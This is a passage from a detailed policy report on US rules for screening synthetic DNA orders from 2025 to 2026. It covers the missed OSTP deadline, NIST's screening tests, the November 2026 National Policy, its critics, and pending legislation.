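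Providers also disagreed about when to call the FBI. Mackelprang proposed that they report a refused order only if their questions had failed to resolve the concern and they had reason to believe the customer might break US law, intentionally or not. She also wanted an independent organization to keep a public collection of sellers' declarations, so customers and funding agencies could find them in one place.

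ARI sent its recommendations on 9 July and focused more on whom the rule should cover. It wanted any institution with federal research funding to buy all its synthetic DNA from compliant sellers, including DNA for privately funded projects. ARI reasoned that universities already had the administrative systems to apply this rule, and that sellers would have a stronger incentive to screen if they could lose a whole university's business. It also wanted the rule to cover federally funded work outside the life sciences, such as industrial biotechnology, so that buyers could not avoid it by charging an order to a different program.

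ARI said the 2025 order already required institution-wide coverage, which is a generous reading. The order lets agencies hold a university responsible when one of its grant recipients breaks the rule, but it does not say the rule applies to purchases made with private money.

ARI also called for Congress to write the funding condition into law. It argued that companies would hesitate to invest in screening technology and staff training if a later president could cancel the requirement. Companies had reason to worry, because the White House ordered a replacement for the Framework nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. It is not known whether any company cut its spending on screening as a result.

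Under ARI's plan, Congress would let agencies update technical details, such as the length of the screening window, without a new law. The plan would also require a full review every two years, rather than every four as in Trump's order. ARI argued that Congress had to act in any case to reach companies that sell only to private customers.

ARI also worried that a buyer could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different companies, none of which would see the whole. It proposed a shared database of flagged sequences and customer profiles. Cryptographic methods would let software search for suspicious patterns across companies without revealing one company's customers to another. Only federal agencies, or an organization acting for them, could access the combined data on customers and orders. ARI also wanted manufacturers to build benchtop synthesizers that send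 records of what they make to a monitoring system.

To make split orders harder, ARI asked OSTP to shorten the screening window to 50 nucleotides by 13 October 2025, a year ahead of the Framework's schedule. In hindsight, that deadline was probably too early. Companies could have changed their software settings, but NIST was still developing a test for 50-nucleotide sequences in October 2026, so there would have been no standard way to check their results. Mackelprang's date of January 2026 was more realistic, because the 200-nucleotide test it relied on already existed.

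### What the AI Action Plan said about screening

The White House addressed screening again on 23 July 2025, 11 days before OSTP's deadline, in America's AI Action Plan, a list of the administration's intended AI policies. Trump's May order had not mentioned AI, but the plan gave AI as a reason for screening, as Biden's 2023 order had. The plan warned that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens, as quoted in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

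The plan made three recommendations on DNA synthesis:

- **Screening:** require all institutions that receive federal funding for scientific research to use synthesis providers and tools with robust sequence screening and customer verification.
- **Enforcement:** create ways to enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation.
- **Data sharing:** have OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for providers to share data, so that they can identify customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.

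The first recommendation was broader than Trump's order, which applied to agencies that fund life-science research. Like ARI, the White House now referred to whole institutions and to research in general, but it did not say whether the requirement would cover privately funded purchases. The second recommendation was the clearest sign so far that the administration wanted to stop relying on sellers' attestations. The White House did not say who would check the sellers or what would happen to those that failed.

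Data sharing was new to the administration's published plans on screening. A company that refuses a suspicious customer has no routine way to warn its competitors, so the customer can try another. But companies promise to keep their customers' designs confidential, and a warning based on a misunderstanding could shut a legitimate scientist out of the whole market. The plan did not explain how to handle either problem.

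The plan set no deadline for these recommendations and could not change the terms of a grant by itself. Supporters of screening still found it encouraging. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, presents the plan as part of the momentum the administration had added to earlier efforts. Epstein and colleagues were more restrained, writing that the plan showed screening was still a priority.

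### The deadline passes

OSTP published no new framework by 3 August 2025. There was still no replacement six months later, when senators introduced a bill that would require screening by law. Mehta and Hopkins described the replacement as "still pending as of March 2026".

By June 2026, Epstein and colleagues were considering whether the new rule might come from NIH instead of the White House. NIH was spending a year reviewing its biosafety and biosecurity policies and could have made DNA screening a condition of its own grants. Such a condition would not have bound other agencies, but Epstein and colleagues thought almost all DNA companies would have met it, because NIH distributes most federal money for life-science research.

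In a two-page briefing on AI and biosecurity dated 16 July 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote that it "has not been able to determine" whether OSTP had carried out the May 2025 order's instructions to replace either the DNA Framework or the separate policy on risky pathogen research. The deadline for the DNA rules had passed more than 11 months earlier.

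In early September 2026, 13 months after the deadline, the HHS preparedness office (ASPR) was still promising on its Framework web page to provide an update "once the new framework is available".

Mehta and Hopkins write that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled important biosecurity policy work at HHS. Their assessment is of HHS in general and does not explain this delay, because OSTP was responsible for replacing the Framework. The Congressional Research Service also gave no reason for the delay when it updated its briefing on 16 November 2026, after the new policy had come out.

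The White House released the other overdue policy, on risky pathogen research, in July 2026, about ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, projects that NIH had already paused would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements for applying the policy. The policy also covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer but, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Scientists had mixed reactions. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy was so vague that agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists'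 news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

### What funders, universities and sellers did in the meantime

Funding agencies gave grantees little guidance on DNA purchases. In May 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* told researchers to pause dangerous gain-of-function work and to expect a new pathogen policy within 120 days. No funder appears to have issued a comparable notice confirming or withdrawing its DNA screening terms. The Department of Energy's terms remained in force by default. Laboratories funded by other agencies had to check their own award documents for screening terms.

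Many universities left their instructions on the Framework in place. In July 2025, Rutgers quoted the new order's 90-day instruction to OSTP alongside the old Framework's requirements, so researchers could see that a change was coming. In October 2025, the University of Central Florida's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still described the Framework as in effect. As late as June 2026, Penn State's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis* still said that federal agencies would require researchers to buy from compliant sellers starting on 26 April 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also kept its compliance guide online.

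Some of these pages may have been out of date, but it was also sensible for a university to keep following the Framework. Many large sellers had already attested, so buying from them cost little extra, and dropping the rule risked breaking the terms of an existing grant.

Sellers had a similar reason to keep their attestations, because a company that withdrew its attestation would have lost the business of any laboratory whose grant still required one. In September 2025, a month after OSTP missed its deadline, Eurofins Genomics still stated on its website that it complied with the Framework. It also told customers that the Framework's stricter second-stage rules would arrive in October 2026 and that it expected to meet them "well in advance", even though the White House had already ordered a replacement for the whole document.

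A few web pages cannot show how common this was, and nobody has published a count of the sellers that renewed their attestations for 2026.

### NIST's tests and standards

NIST kept working on screening throughout the gap, although Trump's order had not assigned it a role. Its main product was the set of 200-nucleotide sequences for testing screening software, which it released through the federal data catalogue on 21 May 2025, 16 days after Trump signed the order (NIST, 2025).

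In August 2025, NIST began offering providers a monthly test of their screening software through three partners. MITRE is a nonprofit that does research for the government, and IBBIS and SecureDNA promote DNA screening. NIST gives each partner a set of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. A provider runs the set through its software, labels each sequence "flag" or "no flag", and returns the labels for scoring. NIST receives only anonymized results.

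To pass, a provider must flag at least 191 of the 200 dangerous sequences (a sensitivity above 0.95) and classify at least 301 of the 400 graded sequences correctly (an accuracy above 0.75). A provider that caught 191 dangerous sequences could therefore wrongly flag 90 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Allowing many more false alarms than missed threats makes sense for security, but it does little to reduce the work of reviewing harmless orders.

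Most providers did much better than the pass mark on false alarms. As of July 2026, NIST reported a median accuracy of 0.9788, or about eight or nine mistakes in 400. The margin was narrower on dangerous sequences. Median sensitivity was 0.9675, so a typical provider missed six or seven of the 200, and one that missed ten would fail.

These results are good, but they probably overstate how well the industry screens, because providers chose whether to take the test and those with poor screening had little reason to volunteer. NIST did not say how many took part or how many failed. Two of its partners, IBBIS and SecureDNA, also offer free screening software, and some of the providers they tested may have been using it. NIST limited that conflict of interest by supplying the test sequences itself.

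NIST also learned how companies handle real orders when it bought DNA for other work. It regularly buys pieces of viral DNA to make reference materials, which laboratories use to check that their diagnostic tests work. In June 2025, it ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) containing the regions that tests use to detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The provider flagged the smallpox sequence during screening and asked NIST for more information. NIST then placed the same order with other providers.

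Nine of the 12 orders in this exercise led to some kind of follow-up before the provider supplied the DNA. Providers processed the other three without asking anything. NIST says the company may not have screened for sequences of concern, its software may have judged the sequences safe, or it may have found a match but recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. EBRC had warned in January 2025 that test orders would produce this kind of ambiguous result. The exercise is also weak evidence of how the companies would have treated an unknown customer, since every order came from a well-known federal agency.

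Progress on customer screening was slower. Mackelprang had asked in June 2025 for a standard within 12 months. In October 2026, NIST wrote that it was still "exploring opportunities" to adapt its guidelines on digital identity and supply-chain security for checking customers. OSTP could have required an outside test of sequence screening well before November 2026, but it had no comparable test for the decisions companies make about their customers.

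NIST also worked with the company Profluent Bio and the Align Foundation to measure the activity of about 40,000 enzyme variants that Profluent's AI tools had designed. This took just over two months from the day NIST received the designs. NIST presents this speed as evidence that laboratories can routinely check whether AI-designed proteins work, which would help screeners judge how dangerous a disguised sequence is likely to be.

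Companies also had an international standard to follow, ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024. It covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes and gene fragments. NIST led the US advisory group for this work. According to Epstein and colleagues, the standard includes screening for harmful sequences of 50 base pairs or more and requires companies to identify their customers and check that each order fits what they know about the customer. It covers only double-stranded DNA. A further part on sequence screening was still under consideration in October 2026.

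### What happened on 13 October 2026

The Framework's stricter second stage nominally took effect on 13 October 2026, but OSTP and the funding agencies seem to have made no public announcement at the time. Some specialists had already stopped expecting the change. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, published in July 2026, calls the rules "in flux" and says OSTP had "intended to impose" the second stage.

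The government was not ready to check whether providers had made the change. Twelve days before the date, NIST was still developing its test set for 50-nucleotide sequences, so providers could show only that their software worked on longer ones. OSTP also appears not to have published the advice it had promised on dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms, so each provider had to decide for itself which of those sequences to flag.

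The date had a more definite effect on some laboratories funded by the Department of Energy. Unless the department had changed its 2024 instructions, its purchasing rule now applied from 50 nucleotides instead of 200, and so covered work with many oligonucleotides. But a seller's attestation still did not show whether the seller had shortened its screening window.

Sellers had their own reasons to switch to 50-nucleotide screening, including the ISO standard and the preparations that companies such as Eurofins Genomics had already announced. It is unknown how many had switched by 13 October.

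## The 2026 National Policy: verified screening in place of attestation

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The 2024 Framework let federally funded laboratories buy from any company that had attested to screening its orders, but the new Policy will require them to buy from a company on a public federal list. To get on the list, a company must have its orders checked by a service or tool that NIST has verified. Laboratories do not have to use the list yet, because the White House is phasing the Policy in until October 2027.

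The details here come from secondary accounts, mainly an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the CITI Program's guide, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which wants Congress to extend screening to all buyers, published its analysis a week after the policy's release. The CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, published its guide on 30 November.

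### From NIST's standards to a laboratory's purchase

NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the definition of a sequence of concern, and verifies the services and tools that check orders. A verified service or tool is called a Screener. NIST's role is much stronger than before, when its standards and tests were voluntary.

A seller that wants federally funded customers then has four main duties:

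- **Sequence screening:** send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a Screener.
- **Customer screening:** verify who the customer is.
- **Reporting:** tell federal authorities about flagged orders.
- **Records:** keep the screening records, and a record of dealings with the customer, for at least eight years.

A seller that meets the requirements is called an Adherent Supplier. HHS, with the Department of Agriculture, maintains a public list of these suppliers. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the subrecipients they pass some of it to, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from listed suppliers.

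According to the CITI Program, providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors can meet the requirements "individually or jointly". A small DNA company could therefore pay an outside Screener instead of building its own software. It would still have to verify customers and follow up on flagged orders, and bear the costs of doing so. In August, Mehta and Hopkins had similarly urged the government to expand the US third-party screening industry and build on NIST's tests.

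The list also gives universities a reliable way to check sellers, which they have needed since the 2025 order attached heavy penalties to their purchases. A purchasing office will only have to look up the seller's name. If a listed company later turns out to have skipped its screening, a university that relied on the list in good faith should have a strong defence.

### One definition of a sequence of concern

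According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NIST will maintain both a list and an algorithm for deciding what counts as a sequence of concern. Screening software needs both, because it must also have a rule for how closely an order has to resemble a listed sequence before being flagged. Under the 2024 Framework, companies chose their own databases and criteria, and their tools often gave different results.

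A common definition should settle many of those disagreements. It also makes testing fairer, because a company cannot fail for following a different but reasonable rule. But if NIST leaves out a dangerous sequence, every Screener that does only the minimum will miss it.

NIST's choices will also largely determine the cost, because someone has to follow up on each flagged sequence. In the study by Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, a definition covering all organisms flagged more than five times as many sequences as one limited to regulated agents.

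The developers of screening tools know the most about these choices, but each would benefit from a standard that suited its own software. They helped NIST try out its test set and will now need NIST's approval to serve Adherent Suppliers. NIST can hardly write a workable standard without their help. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, among the main challenges for screening policy.

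### How NIST will test sellers

NIST will also "red-team" both Screeners and suppliers, acting as an attacker to look for weaknesses. Unlike NIST's monthly software test, this could show how a company's staff treat an order they believe is real.

Undercover orders have been hard to interpret because a company that ships without asking questions may still have screened the order. A separate Screener should make this easier to settle. If NIST has access to the Screener's records, it could check whether the seller sent the order for screening.

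### Reports to the FBI

The 2026 Policy changes who reports to the authorities, although its wording is similar to the 2024 Framework's. In 2024, OSTP asked a company to contact the authorities when it refused an order. Under the 2026 Policy, the Screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier separately reports any concern it could not resolve. NIST will set standard timelines and procedures for these reports.

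This takes some discretion away from companies, which have always been reluctant to report customers to the FBI. The authorities will also receive reports of many orders from legitimate scientists, because most people who order pieces of dangerous viruses are studying them. Mackelprang's 2025 proposal would have limited reports to refused orders from customers who might break the law.

The wider rule could help the FBI find patterns that one seller cannot see, such as a customer who places suspicious orders with several companies. But the FBI would need enough staff to pick those patterns out of routine reports, and customers will want to know who can see their designs. Both concerns depend largely on how much detail NIST's procedures require in each report.

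### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer sold under the Policy must not start a job until a verified Screener has checked and approved the sequence the user entered.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative contrasts this with the 2024 Framework, which it describes as covering the machines' sale. But OSTP had already planned to require built-in screening from 13 October 2026. The White House has added the outside check. Under OSTP's plan, a manufacturer could have installed screening software of its own choice, and nobody would have had to verify that it worked.

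The Policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Those conditions will be difficult to write. An offline machine cannot use an outside Screener, so it needs its own copy of the screening data, which a user might extract and which goes out of date. The machine also cannot report a suspicious job when it happens.

These rules do not cover machines that laboratories already own. The White House encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back but does not require it, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of a report in *Science*.

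### The timetable, and what applies in December 2026

王 gives the length of the phase-in as 340 days, which puts its end on 11 October 2027.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2026 (day 0) | The White House issues the Policy, which replaces the 2024 Framework |
| December 2026 | Laboratories do not yet have to buy from Adherent Suppliers; the 2023 HHS Guidance remains as voluntary advice |
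| Before the purchasing rule can work | NIST sets its standards and verifies Screeners; HHS and the Department of Agriculture list suppliers |
| 11 October 2027 (day 340) | The phase-in ends; the Policy is in full force and supersedes the relevant parts of the HHS Guidance |

The steps between the first and last dates have to happen roughly in order, so a delay at the start holds up everything after it. NIST cannot verify a Screener until it has a standard, a seller cannot qualify until it has a verified Screener to use, and laboratories cannot buy from the list until it includes enough sellers.

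For now, a laboratory's duties depend mainly on the grants it already has. A laboratory that accepted the Department of Energy's 2024 clause, for example, must still buy from sellers that attest to following the old Framework, unless the department has changed its terms. If a laboratory's awards contain no such term, no federal rule requires it to buy screened DNA until the new one starts.

Sellers must also decide whether to renew their yearly attestations, which fall due on 1 January 2027, because some customers' grants may still require one.

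The CITI Program suggests that institutions use the time before the purchasing deadlines to work out how the rules will affect their research. They could start by finding out which companies their laboratories buy from and asking whether those companies intend to qualify. Anyone planning to buy a synthesizer could also ask the manufacturer how the machine will connect to a Screener.

### The 1,500-nucleotide order under the new rules

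Suppose the vaccine researcher who ordered a 1,500-nucleotide gene under the 2024 rules orders it again in November 2027. The gene includes 600 nucleotides from Ebola virus. The university's purchasing office now checks that the provider is on the federal list instead of looking for an attestation on the provider's website.

The provider may also have to ask the researcher for more information at the start. Under the 2024 Framework, a DNA provider had to verify a customer's legitimacy only if the order contained a sequence of concern, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists customer verification as a general duty of suppliers and does not limit it to flagged orders. If NIST and HHS apply it that way, the provider will have to verify the researcher even when the order is for a harmless gene.

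The provider then sends the sequence to a Screener, which applies NIST's definition instead of the provider's own. Ebola virus is a select agent, so the Screener will almost certainly flag the order and report it to the federal authorities. Under the old rules, the FBI would not normally have heard of this order, because the university's biosafety committee had approved the project and the provider had no reason to refuse. Under the new policy, the provider still asks for that approval and can still ship the gene.

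The provider must keep its records until at least November 2035, whereas under the 2024 Framework it could have discarded them in 2030. Wayne State University's page for researchers, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, gives the old three-year minimum, and many other universities will have similar instructions to update.

If the researcher instead makes the gene on a new benchtop synthesizer, a Screener has to give approval before the machine can start, although a synthesizer that the laboratory bought in 2025 can start immediately. If the researcher orders a 25-nucleotide primer, a short piece of DNA used to detect the gene in a sample, the provider does not have to send the order to a Screener because it is below the 50-nucleotide threshold.

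### Criticisms of the design

The scientists who criticized the Policy in *Science* mostly support it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make DNA harder to misuse. They and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University object to what the Policy omits and question whether anyone has the resources to carry it out.

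#### Short orders

Esvelt thinks some important wording is still vague, and he is concerned about the 50-nucleotide threshold. Someone planning an attack could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. No supplier would see the whole sequence, and the Policy does not require screening of the shortest pieces.

A length threshold is practical because screening every short oligonucleotide would produce many more false alarms and add little information. HHS's old argument that it is harder to build a pathogen from very short pieces is weaker than it was in 2010, because assembly methods have improved and Esvelt is particularly worried about skilled people working alone.

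Lowering the threshold would not fully answer his objection, since the main difficulty is that the orders go to different companies. Someone would have to compare orders across the market. A Screener that serves many suppliers might be able to compare the orders it receives, if its contracts and NIST's rules allow it. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a shared database to do this across the market, and the White House's AI Action Plan asked OSTP to work on data sharing between providers.

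#### Machines already in use

Gronvall points out that many benchtop synthesizers are already in laboratories and that people could still misuse them. This gap exists because the government chose to act through a rule about purchases, which doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own.

The government could have gone further, for example by forbidding grant recipients to use unscreened machines after a certain date. That would have forced laboratories to replace working equipment without affecting machines in private hands. A cheaper option is to control the chemicals that some synthesizers need, as OSTP did in 2024, though this checks only the machine's owner and not the sequences being made. The gap should also shrink as old machines wear out, but nobody has published a count of how many are in use or how long they last.

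#### NIST's time and money

Endy's objection is the most serious for the timetable. He says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the White House made NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". NIST could therefore fall behind without violating the Policy.

NIST previously took 15 months to go from announcing its partnership with industry to releasing its first set of test sequences. It now has about 11 months to set standards, settle the definition of a sequence of concern and verify Screeners. It also has to organize red-teaming and work out reporting procedures and the conditions for offline machines.

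NIST's existing test and its work on 50-nucleotide sequences mean that sequence screening could plausibly be ready on time. Customer screening looks less likely to be ready, because NIST had no comparable test for it when the White House issued the Policy.

If NIST is late, the government will have to postpone the purchasing rule or enforce it with few approved sellers. Postponing seems more likely, since OSTP gave laboratories six extra months in 2024 and a shortage of approved sellers could delay ordinary medical research. But another postponement would leave laboratories without a working national rule for longer and give sellers less reason to invest early in meeting the new standards.

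#### The load on biosafety officers

Esvelt also expects the Policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers, who oversee the safe handling of dangerous biological material at universities. But the public list should mean they no longer have to help purchasing offices find and interpret attestations.

Other work for biosafety offices will probably increase. Providers that have to verify more customers will ask for more proof, much of which comes from the biosafety office, such as a record that the university approved a project. Officers may also have to explain to the FBI why a researcher's order was flagged. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will want someone to watch purchases closely. The CITI Program guide does not estimate the hours involved, and the burden will vary greatly between a college that orders a few primers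 and a medical school with several virology laboratories.

If NIST specified standard documents that every supplier must accept as proof of legitimacy, a biosafety office could issue them once for each project instead of answering different questions from each company.

#### What a public list gives away

A public list of approved sellers also gives information to people who want to avoid screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity group. One is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that it should be hard for someone with bad intentions to tell which providers might let an order through. The post appeared the day after the Policy, but the goals date from a strategy the group published in June.

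A company's absence from the list does not by itself show that its screening is weak. It may screen carefully but have no federally funded customers. The list has to be public because buyers need to know where they are allowed to shop, but the government could keep the detailed results of NIST's red-teaming confidential, which would be more useful to someone trying to evade screening.

Monrad and colleagues also want 90 percent of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team exercises, and more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers. NIST's exercises could show how close Adherent Suppliers are to the first target, but they would not measure the second, which also covers companies that never apply for the list.

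#### Other ways to obtain a pathogen

Gronvall's broadest criticism is that the Policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

This argument is about priorities more than a fault in the screening system. The Policy places most of the cost of screening on sellers and their customers, so cancelling it would free little public money for vaccines. But NIST's share has to come from the federal budget, so Gronvall's preferred defences could compete directly with Endy's request for adequate funding.

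## How far a rule tied to federal research money can reach

When the 2026 Policy takes full effect in October 2027, a drug company that pays for its own research will still be free to buy DNA from a seller that does no screening. So will a start-up funded by investors, a laboratory funded by a private foundation, and an individual working at home. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the Policy covers none of them. The select agent and export rules apply regardless of who funds the work, but only to a limited set of controlled sequences.

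The same gap exists among sellers. A company whose customers all pay with private money does not need a place on the federal list, so it has little reason to pay for screening. The White House concedes part of this in the Policy's preamble, where it notes that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. It also wants agencies to carry out the Policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found no detail on how agencies would do this and no means of enforcing it.

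Companies that sell to both federally funded and private customers are a harder case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that a listed supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a Screener, but also that nothing requires such a company to screen its private customers. Both statements can be true if the duty applies only to federally funded orders. NIST and HHS may be able to settle this when they work out the details. If a company had to screen all its orders to stay on the list, the Policy would reach the private customers of every listed seller without a new law.

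### How much of the market federal money touches

Nobody appears to have measured what share of US synthetic DNA goes to federally funded laboratories. Advocates often cite 75 percent, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives as the federally funded share of life-sciences research in late 2024. The center calls the rest a "remaining 25% risk gap". The 75 percent figure is a share of research, not of DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins trace it to a statement by one expert, Rocco Casagrande, rather than to a published study. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* uses the same 25 percent for research on human pathogens, a narrower category.

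The federal share of purchases could be well below 75 percent, because pharmaceutical companies are among the biggest buyers. Epstein and colleagues quote a J. Craig Venter Institute finding that grantees made up much of the market, which suggests a higher share, but the finding dates from 2015 and covers only double-stranded DNA.

Even a precise figure for how much of the market the rule covers would be a poor measure of the remaining danger. Someone who wants to avoid screening will look for a seller that doesn't screen, so most of the risk of deliberate misuse could come from the part of the market the rule misses, even if that part is small.

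Most orders for synthetic DNA may already be screened, even though few sellers can be publicly identified as screening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening identifiable from public information. Anemone Franz of AEI writes in a February 2026 op-ed that members of the IGSC, the industry group, hold most of the world's commercial synthesis capacity, and experts have estimated that only 20 percent of orders go unscreened. These figures are compatible if a few dozen large companies fill most of the orders and hundreds of small ones fill the rest. Some of the small companies may also screen without advertising it.

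The cost per order is the least well-supported number. The published figure of £0.95 covers only checking that the customer is legitimate, and nobody seems to have published a reliable price for the whole process, including expert review of flagged orders.

### Why the rule might spread anyway

A seller may find it simpler to screen every order than only those paid for with federal money. It cannot easily tell which orders those are, because the same laboratory may use a federal grant for one order and a private grant for the next. Once a company has the software and the reviewers, screening every order may cost little more than sorting the orders first. It also protects the company if a private customer turns out to be dangerous. Universities may add to the effect by sending all their orders to listed suppliers, so that no researcher uses an unlisted one by mistake.

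Foreign companies face a similar choice. Under the purchasing rule, Mehta and Hopkins write, a provider in any country must meet US standards to sell to US-funded laboratories. They expect this to push companies towards the ISO standard as well, because a single certificate that several countries accept is cheaper than a separate one for each. They think US screening requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, more than the 30 to 40 percent that US buyers place.

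That estimate assumes a requirement for the whole US market, so a rule covering only federally funded buyers must have a smaller effect. Franz gives the US an even larger share of the market, 55 percent, but Mehta and Hopkins give that figure as the top of the range for all of North America. Their best evidence that foreign firms respond to outside pressure is that BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese providers, take part in the IGSC although China has no national screening policy. The IGSC is a voluntary group, and the two firms' membership does not show that they joined because of the US funding rule.

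The rule's influence on a seller depends on how much federally funded business the seller has. Suppose a hypothetical seller has $20 million in yearly sales, earns a 40 percent margin before screening costs, and spends $500,000 a year on screening.

| Federally funded share of sales | Federally funded sales | Yearly margin at stake | Result of screening to keep those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6 million | $2.4 million | Gains $1.9 million |
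| 6.25% | $1.25 million | $500,000 | Breaks even |
| 2% | $400,000 | $160,000 | Loses $340,000 |

If federally funded customers account for 30 percent of a seller's sales, the seller will screen, because doing so would be worthwhile even if it lost about a third of its private business to less careful rivals. If they account for only 2 percent, the seller is better off giving up those few customers than screening.

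A seller's size also affects whether it would comply. A seller with $2 million in sales has only $240,000 at stake even if 30 percent of its business is federally funded. If screening still cost it $500,000, it would leave the federal market. The Policy's reach among small companies therefore depends on whether they can hire an outside Screener for much less than it costs to build their own system. Mehta and Hopkins propose to help through tax incentives for US companies that sell screening services.

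The rule works worst where it is most needed, because sellers with few federally funded customers drop out and anyone who wants to avoid questions can buy from them. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, in which careful companies pay for screening while the least careful ones limit how much protection it gives. They warn that it could lead to a lasting two-tier market.

The funding rule has even less influence abroad. In interviews, researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS, which promotes DNA screening, that the providers they used did little or no screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* predicted in 2024 that the rule would be a strong incentive in the United States but that other countries would need more. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 paper, observes that how closely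 an order is checked can depend more on which company and country receive it than on how dangerous it is.

### The case for a statute

A law covering every seller would remove the option of dropping out. The seller with 2 percent of its sales at stake could no longer save $500,000 by giving up a few customers, and neither could its rivals. This helps explain why large companies support a mandate that would bind them. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed a Senate bill on screening, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. So has Aclid, which sells screening software and could gain customers from a mandate.

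The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require verified screening and customer checks from every provider, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal money. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test the Screeners, including against sequences designed with AI. The proposal would keep most of the White House's 2026 Policy but change who has to follow it.

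Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the broadest appeal for a statute, an open letter of 3 June 2026. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which carries the text. The signatories accept that the evidence on what AI means for biological threats today is "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening does not depend on that evidence.

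They also asked for a requirement that sellers record orders and sequences. These records would let investigators trace a dangerous agent back to its source even if each order had looked harmless, which screening alone cannot do. They thought the risk of being traced would deter some people from trying. The 2026 Policy requires sellers to keep records for eight years, but only if they want to be on the federal list.

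Two bills would extend screening to the wider market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would apply to companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or sell synthesizers, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would write the rules, audit sellers and test them at random intervals, and the attorney general could sue violators for up to $750,000, or $500,000 for individuals. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August. It is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), from the bill tracker Policy Soup. Both bills went to committee, and in mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging their sponsors to merge them. They will lapse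 if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

The Senate bill also has gaps. It covers sales to people in the United States, so a US company could still ship unscreened DNA abroad if export rules allowed it. A reseller that does not make the DNA it sells seems to fall outside the definition of a covered provider, although resellers of synthesizers are included. The open letter's signatories wanted a duty to keep records of orders, but the bill has no explicit one.

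Its penalties are large enough to matter. For the $20 million seller, a single $750,000 award would cancel a year and a half of savings from not screening. But penalties deter a company only if it expects to be caught, so the random tests probably matter more than the size of the award.

So far Congress has made more progress on a milder bill. The House sent H.R. 3029 to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The bill would support voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, presents it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help companies that want to screen well, but companies that prefer not to screen could ignore them.

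States could also require screening. California's legislature has considered a mandate, and the open letter's signatories encouraged states to adopt requirements based on existing guidelines. But one signatory warns in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and "easy to route around". The same worry came up in Maryland in 2021, when legislators considered requiring sellers to be certified, with fines of up to $1,000 a day. The sponsors withdrew the bill, and Epstein and colleagues report that a state technology trade group had opposed it partly because the group thought the matter needed federal regulation.

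### The case for caution

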